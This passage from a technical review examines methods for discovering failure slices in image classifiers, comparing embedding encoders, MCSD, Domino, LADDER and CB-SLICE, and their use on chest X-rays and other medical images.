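| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3% | 53.3% |

According to *Eyes Wide Shut?*, larger models and more training data helped only in the colour and state categories. But each category has just 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.7 points and small differences mean little. The original CLIP model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had used it to find the confusing pairs.

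Slices defined by orientation, count or position could be hard to find with CLIP. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of left-facing trucks wrong and 4% of right-facing ones. If CLIP embeds the two kinds close together, a group with equal numbers of each has an error rate of 22%, and the embedding can't be used to tell that most of the errors are on left-facing trucks. Domino also uses the classifier's predictions, so it could still separate many of the errors, but it would have trouble grouping them with the left-facing trucks that the classifier got right.

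The pairs don't show how often CLIP confuses images that DINOv2 separates, because the researchers looked only for pairs of that kind. There may be as many that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates. A low similarity in DINOv2 also doesn't mean that it separates the images by the property in the question. Its training mirrors images, which does little to make it encode which way a dog faces, so the low similarity may come from some other difference between the images.

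There is some evidence that DINOv2 contains the missing details. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tried both encoders in LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. LLaVA answered both questions correctly for 5.5% of the 150 pairs when it used CLIP, 13.4% when it used DINOv2 and 18.7% when it used a mixture of one part CLIP to three parts DINOv2. The pairs favoured DINOv2 by design, but mixing in either of two other self-supervised encoders also helped. Even the best score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so the results suggest that the encoders differ but don't show that DINOv2 records such details reliably.

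Newer CLIP models may have less of this problem. *un²CLIP* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP encoders using a model that generates images from CLIP embeddings, and the fine-tuned encoders outperformed the originals on the caption-matching test. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar categories explained many of the CLIP errors that an earlier benchmark had attributed mainly to backgrounds.

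### Few direct tests of DINO encoders

Published tests of DINO-type encoders in slice discovery are very hard to find. The comparisons by Eyuboglu and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues did not include one, and neither did the encoder test in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Konforti and colleagues tested "encoder choice", but they changed the network inside the classifier under test, not the external encoder. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for examining object detectors, uses another external encoder, from the captioning model BLIP-2, to embed both an object and its surroundings.

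The usual benchmarks might not reveal a difference between encoders. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that they mostly involve simple correlations in whole images, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. Recording the number of objects or their arrangement gives an encoder little advantage on these datasets. A better test would plant slices defined by count, position and viewpoint, then run the same search with CLIP and DINOv3 embeddings.

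### Changing the encoder in MCSD

MCSD, the method from *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, gives each image *i* a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. With ℓᵢ as the classifier's loss on the image, it maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

Here qᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is among the ten nearest neighbours of image *i* in the embedding and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the share of the *n* images that the group may contain, and λ controls how much the links between neighbours count. Because every image has ten neighbours, favouring links inside the group also reduces links to images outside it. MCSD returns the images with the highest weights. It trains a small classifier on the embeddings to find similar images in a test set.

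The encoder decides which images are neighbours, and this can outweigh the losses. With λ at 1, as in the benchmark, adding an isolated image with a loss of 3 raises the total by 3. Adding an image with a loss of only 0.5 raises it by 8.5 if the image and each of four others already in the group are among each other's nearest neighbours, because each of those four pairs adds two links and each link adds 1.

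Changing the encoder made little difference on CelebA. The groups of blond faces that MCSD found with its three encoders each contained roughly 130 images, so the largest gap in accuracy between them, 4.5 points, amounts to about six images. Changing λ mattered more. With the CLIP vision transformer, accuracy on the group ranged from 18.1% to 45.1% as λ varied between 0 and 3.

A developer using MCSD should therefore probably tune its settings before trying other encoders. But the ablation covered only one dataset, and the most obvious failure there, on blond men, should be easy for all three encoders to represent. The encoders might have differed more on a slice defined by viewpoint.

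### Does using CLIP explain PlaneSpot's last place?

On the 886 public benchmark settings, all four methods searched embeddings from the same CLIP vision transformer. The table gives precision-at-10.

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

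Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot for the classifier's own features, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* also ran it on those features. Switching to CLIP may have hurt PlaneSpot because the method reduces embeddings to two dimensions. A classifier's own features vary mainly in ways that relate to its few categories, so two dimensions may keep much of what matters. CLIP embeddings describe far more about an image, and a two-dimensional map could lose much of that information. Alblas and colleagues, using a different reduction technique, needed 140 dimensions to capture 90% of the variation in their CLIP-type embeddings of dog photographs.

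CLIP can't fully explain PlaneSpot's weaker results, though. Like PlaneSpot, Spotlight was designed for a classifier's own features and was given CLIP embeddings, yet it beat PlaneSpot on all three causes. Among CelebA's blond faces, the classifier was 26.3% accurate on the group Spotlight found and 68.4% accurate on PlaneSpot's group, which is not far below its 76.4% accuracy on all blond faces.

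*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* ranked PlaneSpot last but did not run it on the classifier's own features, which it was designed to use, so the cause of the low ranking is untested. The ranking shows that PlaneSpot works poorly with CLIP on these images, and is not evidence against searching a classifier's own features. Still, PlaneSpot might not do better with those features, since they did worse than CLIP when both were used with Domino's clustering on an overlapping set of benchmark settings.

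### Subtracting the class average

What a developer does with an embedding before clustering can also determine which groups appear. Alblas and colleagues used PE-Core, a recent CLIP-type encoder, and replaced the embedding e(x) of each image in category *c* with

r(x) = e(x) − ē_c,

where ē_c is the category's average embedding. They assume that an embedding is roughly the sum of one part for the object and another for its surroundings. If a breed appears in many different places, the surroundings largely cancel in the average, and subtracting it removes mostly the breed.

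The silhouette score for grouping images by category shows how much of the category remains.

| Images | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.64 | −0.13 |
| Military vehicles, three datasets combined | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Military vehicles, three videos from Ukraine | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Subtraction worked best on the dogs, whose surroundings varied most. It had little effect on the video frames because their embeddings weren't strongly grouped by vehicle type to begin with. In the combined military data, the method then found 22 groups, most of them from a single dataset. For footage, Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting the average of each video instead.

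Subtracting each category's average embedding can push images with the same setting apart when a category usually appears in one setting, which is the same condition that produces correlation slices. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for snow and 0 otherwise, and 80% of huskies but only 10% of terriers are in snow. The averages are then 0.8 for huskies and 0.1 for terriers. After subtraction, a husky in snow has a value of 0.2, a terrier in snow 0.9 and a terrier indoors −0.1. The husky in snow is now closer to the terrier indoors than to the terrier in snow.

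Small samples can cause a similar problem. Alblas and colleagues computed the averages for 93 breeds from 762 validation images, or about eight per breed, so some of the surroundings probably remained in the averages. They also did not compare the failures found with and without subtraction, so it is unclear whether subtraction helped find more failure slices.

Subtraction matters only when a search covers several categories at once. Within one category, it shifts every embedding by the same amount and leaves the distances between images unchanged, so it would not change the clusters found by a method that searches each category separately, as GEORGE does.

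## Does the answer change for medical images?

Chest X-rays are a hard test for encoders trained on web photographs. They are all grey and show the same part of the body. The property behind a failure may be a chest drain, a pacemaker or the projection (the direction in which the X-ray beam crosses the body). An anterior-posterior (AP) projection, taken from front to back, makes the heart look larger than a posterior-anterior (PA) one, so it is harder to judge whether the heart is enlarged. Web captions rarely mention any of this, but a classifier trained on X-rays has to represent at least the properties it uses.

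### Domino's test on chest X-rays

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's clustering on five embeddings of X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images from one hospital. They trained two of the encoders on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. One used ConVIRT, a method that matches images with text much as CLIP does, and the other used a variant of CLIP's training procedure. They did not include ordinary CLIP. The other three embeddings came from BiT, from a network trained on ImageNet, and from the classifier under test.

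With simulated classifiers, ConVIRT reached an average precision-at-10 of 0.765 (95% confidence interval 0.747 to 0.784). BiT, the best encoder trained without text, reached 0.695 (0.674 to 0.716). It is unclear how much of this lead comes from training on reports, because ConVIRT also learned from X-rays and BiT did not. A smaller test on brain-wave recordings compared two encoders that had both learned from such recordings. The one trained with neurologists' reports scored 0.697 and the other scored 0.532. But the other had learned only to detect seizures, so the reports were not the only difference in their training.

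ConVIRT also had the advantage of training on images from the same hospital as the test images, because it learned from 70% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR, none of whom were in the test set. A downloaded encoder would lack this advantage, so a developer who applies one to another hospital's images may see a smaller benefit.

These scores are higher than those on photographs, where CLIP reached 0.570, but the X-ray test was easier. Correlation slices made up 76% of the simulated X-ray settings, compared with 47% for photographs, and Eyuboglu and colleagues found rare slices the hardest to recover. The simulated X-ray classifiers were also right more often outside the slice (80% of the time versus 75%), so fewer unrelated errors interfered with the search.

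With trained classifiers, the classifier's own features did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive with the text-trained encoders on correlation slices. This matches the pattern on photographs, probably for the same reason. The correlation result is the firmest because about four-fifths of the X-ray settings involve correlation slices.

Correlation slices may also be the most common kind in medicine. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures, and six of their eight medical imaging examples are correlation slices. In one example, melanoma classifiers rely on the ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles. But published cases probably favour failures that people can notice, so they may underrepresent errors on rare disease subtypes, which are easier to overlook than ink.

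### What the classifier's own features find in practice

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, searched the features learned by classifiers for two lung conditions. They inserted a layer of 128 numbers just before the final layer and trained only the new layer, so that the smaller embedding would keep what matters for the prediction. They clustered images with and without the disease separately, and ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the classifier's confidence and the true label.

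For collapsed lungs, the search found the known reliance on chest drains. The classifier gave a higher score for a collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed. This helped explain a performance gap between men and women that earlier researchers could not account for. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one of the two datasets, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

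The second condition was atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. After looking through the best and worst groups, the researchers suspected that heart-monitor cables explained the difference, so they labelled 100 images from each group to check.

| X-rays | Best group: share with cables | Worst group: share with cables |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

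As expected for a correlation slice, the classifier did well when cables and disease went together and badly when they did not. Olesen and colleagues did not run the same search with an external encoder, which might have found the cables too. *LADDER* (2024), which projects the classifier's own features into a space shared with text, beat Domino on medical images and reported a 50% improvement in precision-at-10 over its baselines.

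In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared more encoders, using photographs of skin lesions. They clustered the embeddings and then trained a classifier to do well on every cluster. A small network (ResNet-18) and MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, gave the best results, while CLIP and DINOv2 had larger drops on the worst patient groups. This is only indirect evidence about slices, because the score measures the retrained classifier. The embeddings also come from that classifier's encoder, so the ranking may partly reflect which network is best at classifying skin lesions. The number of clusters varied too, from five with DINOv2 to ten with CLIP.

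Differences between X-ray machines may not be as easy to see as drains and cables. Halimi and colleagues grouped X-rays by their mix of coarse structure and fine detail. In one collection, the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.645 in their worst group, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 in groups defined by age, sex or projection. However, the group in which they pooled all clusters of fewer than ten images has the same AUC, so the images in the worst group may share little except being unusual.

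Halimi and colleagues also tried a method that finds outliers by their distance from other images in a network's feature space. On the same X-rays, its outliers had an AUC 0.08 below the overall value, while those from their own method were 0.19 below. Across nine combinations of disease and dataset, the AUC was below average for seven of the groups based on the image signal and five of those based on learned features. This somewhat supports their view that learned features miss such failures, though finding outliers is a different task from finding coherent slices.

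### Adding reports and records to the embedding

Hospitals usually have data besides the image. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested whether adding the radiologist's report and the technical metadata stored with each X-ray improves the search. They used BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on images and text from biomedical articles. Its image encoder embedded the X-ray, and its text encoder embedded the report and a short text version of the metadata. They then concatenated these vectors with equal weight, reduced the dimensions and applied Domino's clustering.

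They planted one slice of each kind in MIMIC-CXR:

- **Correlation:** in training a classifier for collapsed lungs, they gave support devices such as tubes a correlation of 0.7 with the absence of the disease.
- **Rare:** in training a classifier for enlarged hearts, only 2% of the positive images were side views.
- **Noisy labels:** they flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal views.

For each slice, they trained 100 small networks on resampled sets of 1,000 images and searched 300 test images, 60 of them from the slice. The table gives average precision-at-10. Its last row gives the share of all errors that had the planted property, which is the score expected from picking errors at random.

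| What the embedding contains | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| No embedding, all errors | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

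The highest score, 0.909 for metadata on the rare slice, is the least surprising because the slice consisted of side views and the metadata include the view. A developer with those records could compute the accuracy for each view directly and would not need a slice discovery method.

Reports are more useful because they can mention things that no database field records. The report alone scored slightly higher than the image alone on all three slices. Liu and colleagues also used the reports to help name the slices, by looking for words that were more common in the reports of a failing group than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. For the correlation slice, these words included "tube" and "line". For the noisy-label slice, the most distinctive word was "portable", which is only an indirect clue, because portable machines usually take frontal views from front to back.

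Noisy labels made the search unstable. The image embedding did no better than picking errors at random, and combining all three sources did worse. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs returned no valid slice, even though the metadata also record the slice's defining property, so the representation can't have been the main problem. Liu and colleagues explain that the networks also made many errors on negative images, which outnumbered the 60 images in the slice, so the clustering had too few slice images to form a stable group. Scores rose for every embedding when the slice grew from 20% to 30% of the test set, but some of that rise is automatic because a larger slice contains more of the errors.

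The table covers one classifier and one planted property for each cause, so it is weak evidence of which combination would work best elsewhere. The classifier's own features were not an option, because Liu and colleagues designed the method for classifiers whose internals are hidden.

### Ordinary CLIP and BiomedCLIP

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared BiomedCLIP with ordinary CLIP on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. If an encoder needs medical training to be useful, BiomedCLIP should reveal failures that CLIP misses. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect enlarged hearts and searched its predictions on 22,281 test images with a version of Domino that leaves out the true labels, so that a hospital could also use it on new patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Domino returned 15 groups with each encoder.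 For comparison, they also split the same images by recorded attributes such as age, sex, race and projection. Sensitivity in the table is the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier detected.

| Groups defined by | Accuracy, lowest to highest | Sensitivity, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.80–0.94 | 0.39–0.60 |
| CLIP | 0.61–0.92 | 0.10–0.98 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.61–0.94 | 0.09–0.96 |

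Both encoders produced much wider gaps than the metadata did, and their ranges are nearly the same. But this similarity is probably due largely to the classifier's predictions, which the search receives with either encoder. The group with an accuracy of 0.61 consists almost entirely of images that the classifier called positive, and Bissoto and colleagues found no other property that explained it. The published rates imply that roughly 58% of the classifier's positive predictions are correct, so a list of those predictions, made without any embedding, would have about the same accuracy as the worst group.

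Without the groups that the researchers linked to positive predictions, accuracy ranges from 0.83 to 0.92 with CLIP and from 0.80 to 0.94 with BiomedCLIP. Neither range is wider than the one for metadata. The predictions also affect sensitivity, because a group with mostly negative predictions will have low sensitivity whatever else its images share. For example, one CLIP group contained many men with a high body mass index (BMI), and the classifier detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. Among all patients with a BMI above 40, it detected 47%, the same as its average. High BMI alone therefore can't explain the failure, and a hospital that sent every patient with a high BMI for manual review would be misjudging the cause.

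An earlier result on skin lesions looks similar. In 2025, Bissoto and colleagues used ordinary CLIP and found a group of 738 lesions on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all of the group were false alarms. Their search weighted the predictions five times as heavily as it did on X-rays.

The embedding made more difference to what the groups contained. Four of BiomedCLIP's 15 groups had a clear link to lung disease, such as fluid around the lungs. None of CLIP's did, though seven had some association with edema, or fluid in the lungs. BiomedCLIP also returned a group of older patients but none associated with BMI. Both encoders separated side views from frontal ones, and both returned a group in which pacemakers were common, so an encoder trained on web photographs, as CLIP was, can pick up at least some medical objects. The pacemaker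 groups had the second-lowest accuracy in their sets, 0.76 with CLIP and 0.73 with BiomedCLIP.

To test whether the pacemaker group was useful, the researchers retrained the classifier to do better on the version of the group found with CLIP. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

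Bissoto and colleagues' explanation for why BiomedCLIP found age is doubtful. They suggest that the radiology reports in its training data mention age more often than BMI. But BiomedCLIP learned from 15 million image-text pairs in published articles, and only 222,000 of them contained X-rays, according to *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict patients' age and BMI from its embeddings, with five possible ranges for each. The classifiers were right for 56.5% of patients on age and 54.2% on BMI, so the embeddings appear to contain both.

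Pérez-García and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare BiomedCLIP with RAD-DINO, a version of DINOv2 that they trained further on 838,000 medical images without text. One task was to detect chest tubes, the devices behind the best-known failure slice in this field. They scored each encoder by average precision, which is 100 when every image with a tube ranks above every image without one.

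| Encoder | Training data | Chest tubes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Web images and captions | 25–30 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 46 |
| RAD-DINO | X-rays only | 91 |

RAD-DINO also takes in larger images, which helps with thin objects, but it still outperformed the encoders trained to match images with text when the researchers gave it images of the usual size. They argue that the reports used as text limit those encoders. Radiologists often describe a healthy chest with a stock phrase, so training an encoder to match images with reports pushes it to give very different healthy chests similar embeddings. CLIP is similarly biased towards whatever captions mention.

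A linear classifier trained on labelled tubes has an easier task than a clustering algorithm without labels, and neither Eyuboglu and colleagues nor Bissoto and colleagues tried an encoder like RAD-DINO. So far, the evidence shows that medical training changes which slices a search returns, but not that it clearly widens the accuracy gaps between them. Ordinary CLIP is therefore a reasonable place to start, but if a search with it finds no failures linked to lung disease, the classifier may still have some.

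## Can the classifier's own view be combined with an external encoder?

CLIP can describe the groups it finds, but it may sort images by properties that the classifier ignores. Groups found with the classifier's own features come without descriptions. Several methods try to preserve the information the classifier responds to and still produce descriptions.

Domino weakly combines the classifier's view with an external encoder by clustering CLIP embeddings together with the classifier's predictions. Each prediction is only a category name, so it records that the classifier called a husky a malamute, but not why. If snow caused one such mistake and blur caused another, the two photographs have the same true label and the same prediction, so only CLIP can separate them, and it might do so by something irrelevant, such as a fence. In the FACTS ablation, adding the predicted category to CLIP did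 not improve results, but adding the full set of category scores did.

A developer could join the classifier's features and the CLIP embedding into one vector. But only the CLIP part can be compared with a phrase, so a group whose images are similar only in the classifier's features would still have no description.

### Translating features into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, translate one set of numbers into the other. They build on work by Lenc and Vedaldi, who in 2015 used a trained linear layer to join the lower part of one network to the upper part of another. For images xᵢ with own features g(xᵢ) and CLIP embeddings e(xᵢ), the translation uses the matrix W and vector b that minimise

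(1/n) Σᵢ ‖W g(xᵢ) + b − e(xᵢ)‖².

Fitting W and b is an ordinary linear regression for each number in the CLIP embedding. It needs no labels or captions, only a set of images to run through both encoders. After fitting, you can compare W g(x) + b with the CLIP embedding of any phrase.

Moayeri and colleagues chose a linear map because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features. If the classifier gives two images identical features, the map gives them identical translations, so it cannot add information about a fence that the classifier doesn't represent. It can still lose or mislabel information.

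Suppose a classifier has two features for photographs of huskies, one for snow and one for low contrast, while the external space has one for snow and one for fences. Each feature is 1 if the property is present and 0 otherwise. Snow, low contrast and fences each occur in half the photographs, independently of one another. The best map from the classifier's features to the external space copies the snow value and gives every photograph a fence value of 0.5. This removes the information about fences, which the classifier ignores, and that is the purpose of the method. But it also removes the information about low contrast, because the external space has no feature for it.

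Suppose the classifier gets 80% of the huskies right. Snow and low contrast each appear in 60% of the correctly classified photographs and 10% of the misclassified ones. Subtracting the average features of the misclassified huskies from those of the others gives (0.5, 0.5), which the map translates to (0.5, 0). The closest phrase would mention snow but not contrast, although both are equally associated with the errors.

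A second classifier has only the contrast feature. In the images used to fit its map, 80% of the low-contrast photographs show snow, compared with 20% of the rest. The best map is then

snow = 0.2 + 0.6 × (low contrast),

so a difference of 0.5 in contrast becomes a difference of 0.3 in snow. The description again mentions snow, but this classifier has no snow feature. Konforti and colleagues' objection that an external model can name the wrong cause therefore applies to translated features as well. A developer could detect the problem by translating snowy photographs with normal contrast. They would all get a snow value of 0.2, the same as photographs without snow.

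### Testing what the map preserves

Moayeri and colleagues measured R², the share of the variation in the target embeddings that the map predicts on new images, and found values above 0.6 for many pairs of models. A high R² doesn't guarantee that the map preserves the information a slice search needs. If 60% of the variation in CLIP embeddings were between categories, a map that gave every image the average embedding for its category would score 0.6, but its output wouldn't distinguish huskies in snow from other huskies. Measuring R² within each category would be a more relevant test. Fitting the map on images the classifier was not trained on would probably also help, because training tends to shrink the variation within a category.

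In their second test, Moayeri and colleagues translated one model's features into another model's space and applied the second model's final layer. Retained accuracy is the resulting accuracy divided by the second model's usual accuracy. Many models' features translated well into CLIP's space. Translation out of CLIP's space worked less well, which they attribute mainly to its relatively few dimensions.

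Mapping in the reverse direction, from CLIP to the classifier, could show how much of the classifier's behaviour CLIP can account for. A developer would use a linear map to translate CLIP embeddings into the classifier's feature space, apply the classifier's final layer and check which of its errors reappear. Errors that don't reappear may depend on information that a linear map cannot recover from CLIP. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits maps in both directions, so the necessary tools exist.

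The translated features can also be compared with phrases. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the images in a category by how close their translated features were to "in snow". For categories usually pictured in snow, the lowest-ranked images were those without snow, which are likely members of a correlation slice. On a dataset with 28 labelled attributes, translated ResNet-50 features detected the attributes with an AUC of 0.8. Parts of objects were the easiest to detect and colours the hardest. Most models did little better than chance at recognising digits, but CLIP also struggled, so a poor result can be due to either the classifier's features or CLIP.

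How the map is trained also affects what it preserves. Moayeri and colleagues trained it to match each image to its category name instead of its CLIP image embedding. This improved accuracy by about 5% on tasks related to the training categories, but lowered it by about 11% on unrelated tasks such as recognising textures and hair colour. Because slices often depend on properties unrelated to the category, matching image embeddings is the better choice for finding them.

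### LADDER: from translated features to tested hypotheses

*LADDER* applies this kind of map to slice discovery. For each category, it translates the features of the held-out images and subtracts the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones:

Δ = W (ḡ_right − ḡ_wrong).

The constant b cancels, and so does most of the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Δ should point towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack.

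The method then retrieves the sentences whose embeddings best match Δ (200 for photographs, 100 for medical images). The sentences can come from any suitable collection of text, such as automatic captions or radiology reports, and need not describe the images being searched. A language model uses only these sentences, and no images, to propose attributes that the classifier may depend on. It then writes five test sentences for each attribute.

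To test an attribute, LADDER averages the embeddings of the attribute's test sentences and measures how well each image's translated features match that average. Images that score below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. They form a slice if their error rate is much higher than the whole category's.

On Waterbirds, the sentences retrieved for water-birds mentioned boats, lakes and the ocean. The classifier was right on 97% of the water-birds that matched "docks and boats" and 68.8% of the rest. In the collapsed-lung task, the classifier was right on 97.7% of the X-rays that matched "chest tube" and 48.1% of the rest, which agrees with what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found by hand.

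The table compares precision-at-10 with that of Domino and FACTS.

| Slice | Domino | FACTS | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-birds on land | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Land-birds on water | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blond men | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cats outdoors | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Dogs indoors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Collapsed lung without a drain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Breast cancer without calcification | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

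A difference of 0.1 is one image out of ten. On photographs, LADDER had no advantage over FACTS and beat Domino on only one slice, by two images. The 50% improvement on medical images amounts to three more correct images for one slice and two more for the other. The method looks most promising here, but two slices are too few to show that it generally works better on medical data.

### Does the map deserve the credit?

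*LADDER* attributes its results partly to translating the classifier's features, whereas Domino embeds the images directly. *LADDER*'s five ablations compare captioning models, language models, costs and vision-language encoders, but none tests this claim by replacing the translated features with the images' own CLIP embeddings. The choice of language model made little difference, and the method found the chest tube with each of the four X-ray encoders tested. The choice of captioning model mattered more. After retraining with the discovered attributes, the classifier's accuracy on the worst group was highest with captions from GPT-4o and lowest with captions from ClipCap, a simpler model.

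In another variant, a vision-language model described the correctly classified images directly, and the language model worked from those descriptions. This avoids using the map to propose attributes, but it also replaces the retrieved sentences, so it doesn't isolate the map's effect either. Running LADDER once with translated features and once with ordinary CLIP embeddings, with everything else unchanged, would isolate that effect.

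An attribute suggested by a language model may also be only a guess, so LADDER tests every suggestion. For example, one artificial dataset consists of bird photographs with a yellow box and a red box added. In one category, the yellow box was nearly always to the left of the red one, and the classifier learned to rely on this. The language model correctly suggested the relative position of the boxes, but it also suggested small birds and birds on branches. The dataset was built to show that a language model can reason about position, and the captions described where the boxes were. CLIP often represents position poorly, so a test based on its embeddings may fail to confirm such a suggestion.

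The test may be too easy to pass. An image's match with a test sentence and its category score are both weighted sums of the classifier's own features. Suppose the sentence is "a child holding a stethoscope". If the classifier fails to recognise a stethoscope, the translated features will probably resemble those of a stethoscope less closely, and the image will match the sentence poorly whether or not it shows a child. Accuracy would then be lower among the poor matches even if children had nothing to do with the errors.

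LADDER's results for ImageNet's stethoscope category are consistent with this concern.

| Suggested attribute | Accuracy on matching images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Littmann branding | 95.2% | 51.3% |
| Dual-head stethoscopes | 95.2% | 53.7% |
| Medical settings | 93.3% | 51.3% |
| Children with stethoscopes | 93.6% | 58.2% |
| Colours such as yellow or copper | 87.8% | 55.6% |

Five very different attributes all produced gaps of more than 30 points. The gaps could all be real, but a simpler explanation is that they all depend on how clearly the classifier detects a stethoscope. Removing the category's text embedding from the test sentences would reduce this effect. A stronger check would use human labels or the images' own CLIP embeddings to decide which photographs contain a child, so that the classifier's features don't affect the grouping.

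Translation is also limited because a classifier can represent a property without using it. Δ includes any difference between the correctly classified and misclassified images, even one that has little effect on the final layer's output. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) addresses this by isolating the features that matter most to a prediction and translating only those. Its method explains individual predictions, but LADDER could isolate features the same way before averaging. InfEmbed avoids translation by comparing images through the training examples that influenced their predictions, but it doesn't describe its groups in words.

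### CB-SLICE: building the words into the classifier

Konforti and colleagues avoid the map by using concept bottleneck models, whose decisions already depend on named concepts such as "black bill" or "lake". Their method, CB-SLICE, replaces the external embedding with the network's predicted concepts.

It begins by finding the concepts most involved in the errors. Let p be the predicted probability that a concept is present, ŷ the network's category probabilities, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ the probabilities after setting the concept to present or absent. The concept's score for an image is

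(1 − p) · KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + p · KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Concepts that change the decision get high scores. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images in each category and keeps the top ten concepts.

It then clusters only the misclassified images, using a Gaussian mixture on the logits, log(p / (1 − p)), of the chosen concepts. Two extra loss terms favor groups from which a simple classifier can recover both the true and the predicted concepts. Images in the same group therefore tend to share concept mistakes. To describe a group, the method changes each concept in turn and reports those that most affect which group an image belongs to.

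The table gives precision-at-10 for networks that learned the concepts first and the categories afterwards.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from ignoring the images that the network got right. On Waterbirds, the published accuracies imply that about 28 of the 31 misclassified land-birds were on water and 23 of the 84 misclassified water-birds were on land. Listing each category's errors, without any embedding, would therefore score about 0.59 on average. Konforti and colleagues also measured the share of each entire group that came from the planted slice, and found 0.70 for CB-SLICE and 0.17 for Domino. The error lists would again score 0.59, so leaving out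 the correct predictions could explain most of that gap.

The comparison favoured CB-SLICE in two other ways. The researchers chose the number of groups for Domino and GEORGE by silhouette score, which gave Domino only two groups on CelebA, although its developers normally fit 25. CB-SLICE had 16, and because precision-at-10 counts the best match, a method with more groups has more chances to score well. The concept lists also included the properties that defined the planted slices, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

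The ablations support CB-SLICE's design. Using only the error-prone concepts worked better than using all of them on Waterbirds, and the two extra loss terms improved the groups on MNIST-Sum. When a linear layer replaced the Gaussian mixture, group membership predicted the concepts less accurately, by up to about 10 points. With a different network architecture on Waterbirds, CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 hardly changed, at 0.79, while Domino's fell to 0.51. But no ablation clusters CLIP embeddings or ordinary features with the same algorithm, so the contribution of the concepts themselves is unknown.

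The descriptions are CB-SLICE's main advantage. In one group of land-birds that the network misclassified as water-birds, the method identified a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized were water-birds, so this mistake would strongly affect the decision. The network was right on about 80% of land-birds on water, so the background alone couldn't explain the errors. For a group of misclassified women in CelebA, Domino's descriptions included "man", which may reflect the wrong prediction more than anything in the images.

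CB-SLICE can also separate two kinds of failure. In some groups, the network gets a concept wrong, such as reading a handwritten 3 as a 2, and a developer would add more varied examples of that digit. In others, the network predicts every concept correctly but still chooses the wrong category, usually because the combination of concepts was rare in training, and a developer would add more examples of that combination.

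These explanations apply only to the concept bottleneck model, which can fail differently from the classifier a developer wants to test. On MetaShift, an ordinary network correctly classified 76% of dogs indoors, compared with 48% for the two-stage concept model. Training a concept model to find an existing classifier's slices could therefore exaggerate some failures and miss others. The method also needs a complete and accurate list of concepts, and Konforti and colleagues leave incomplete lists to future work.

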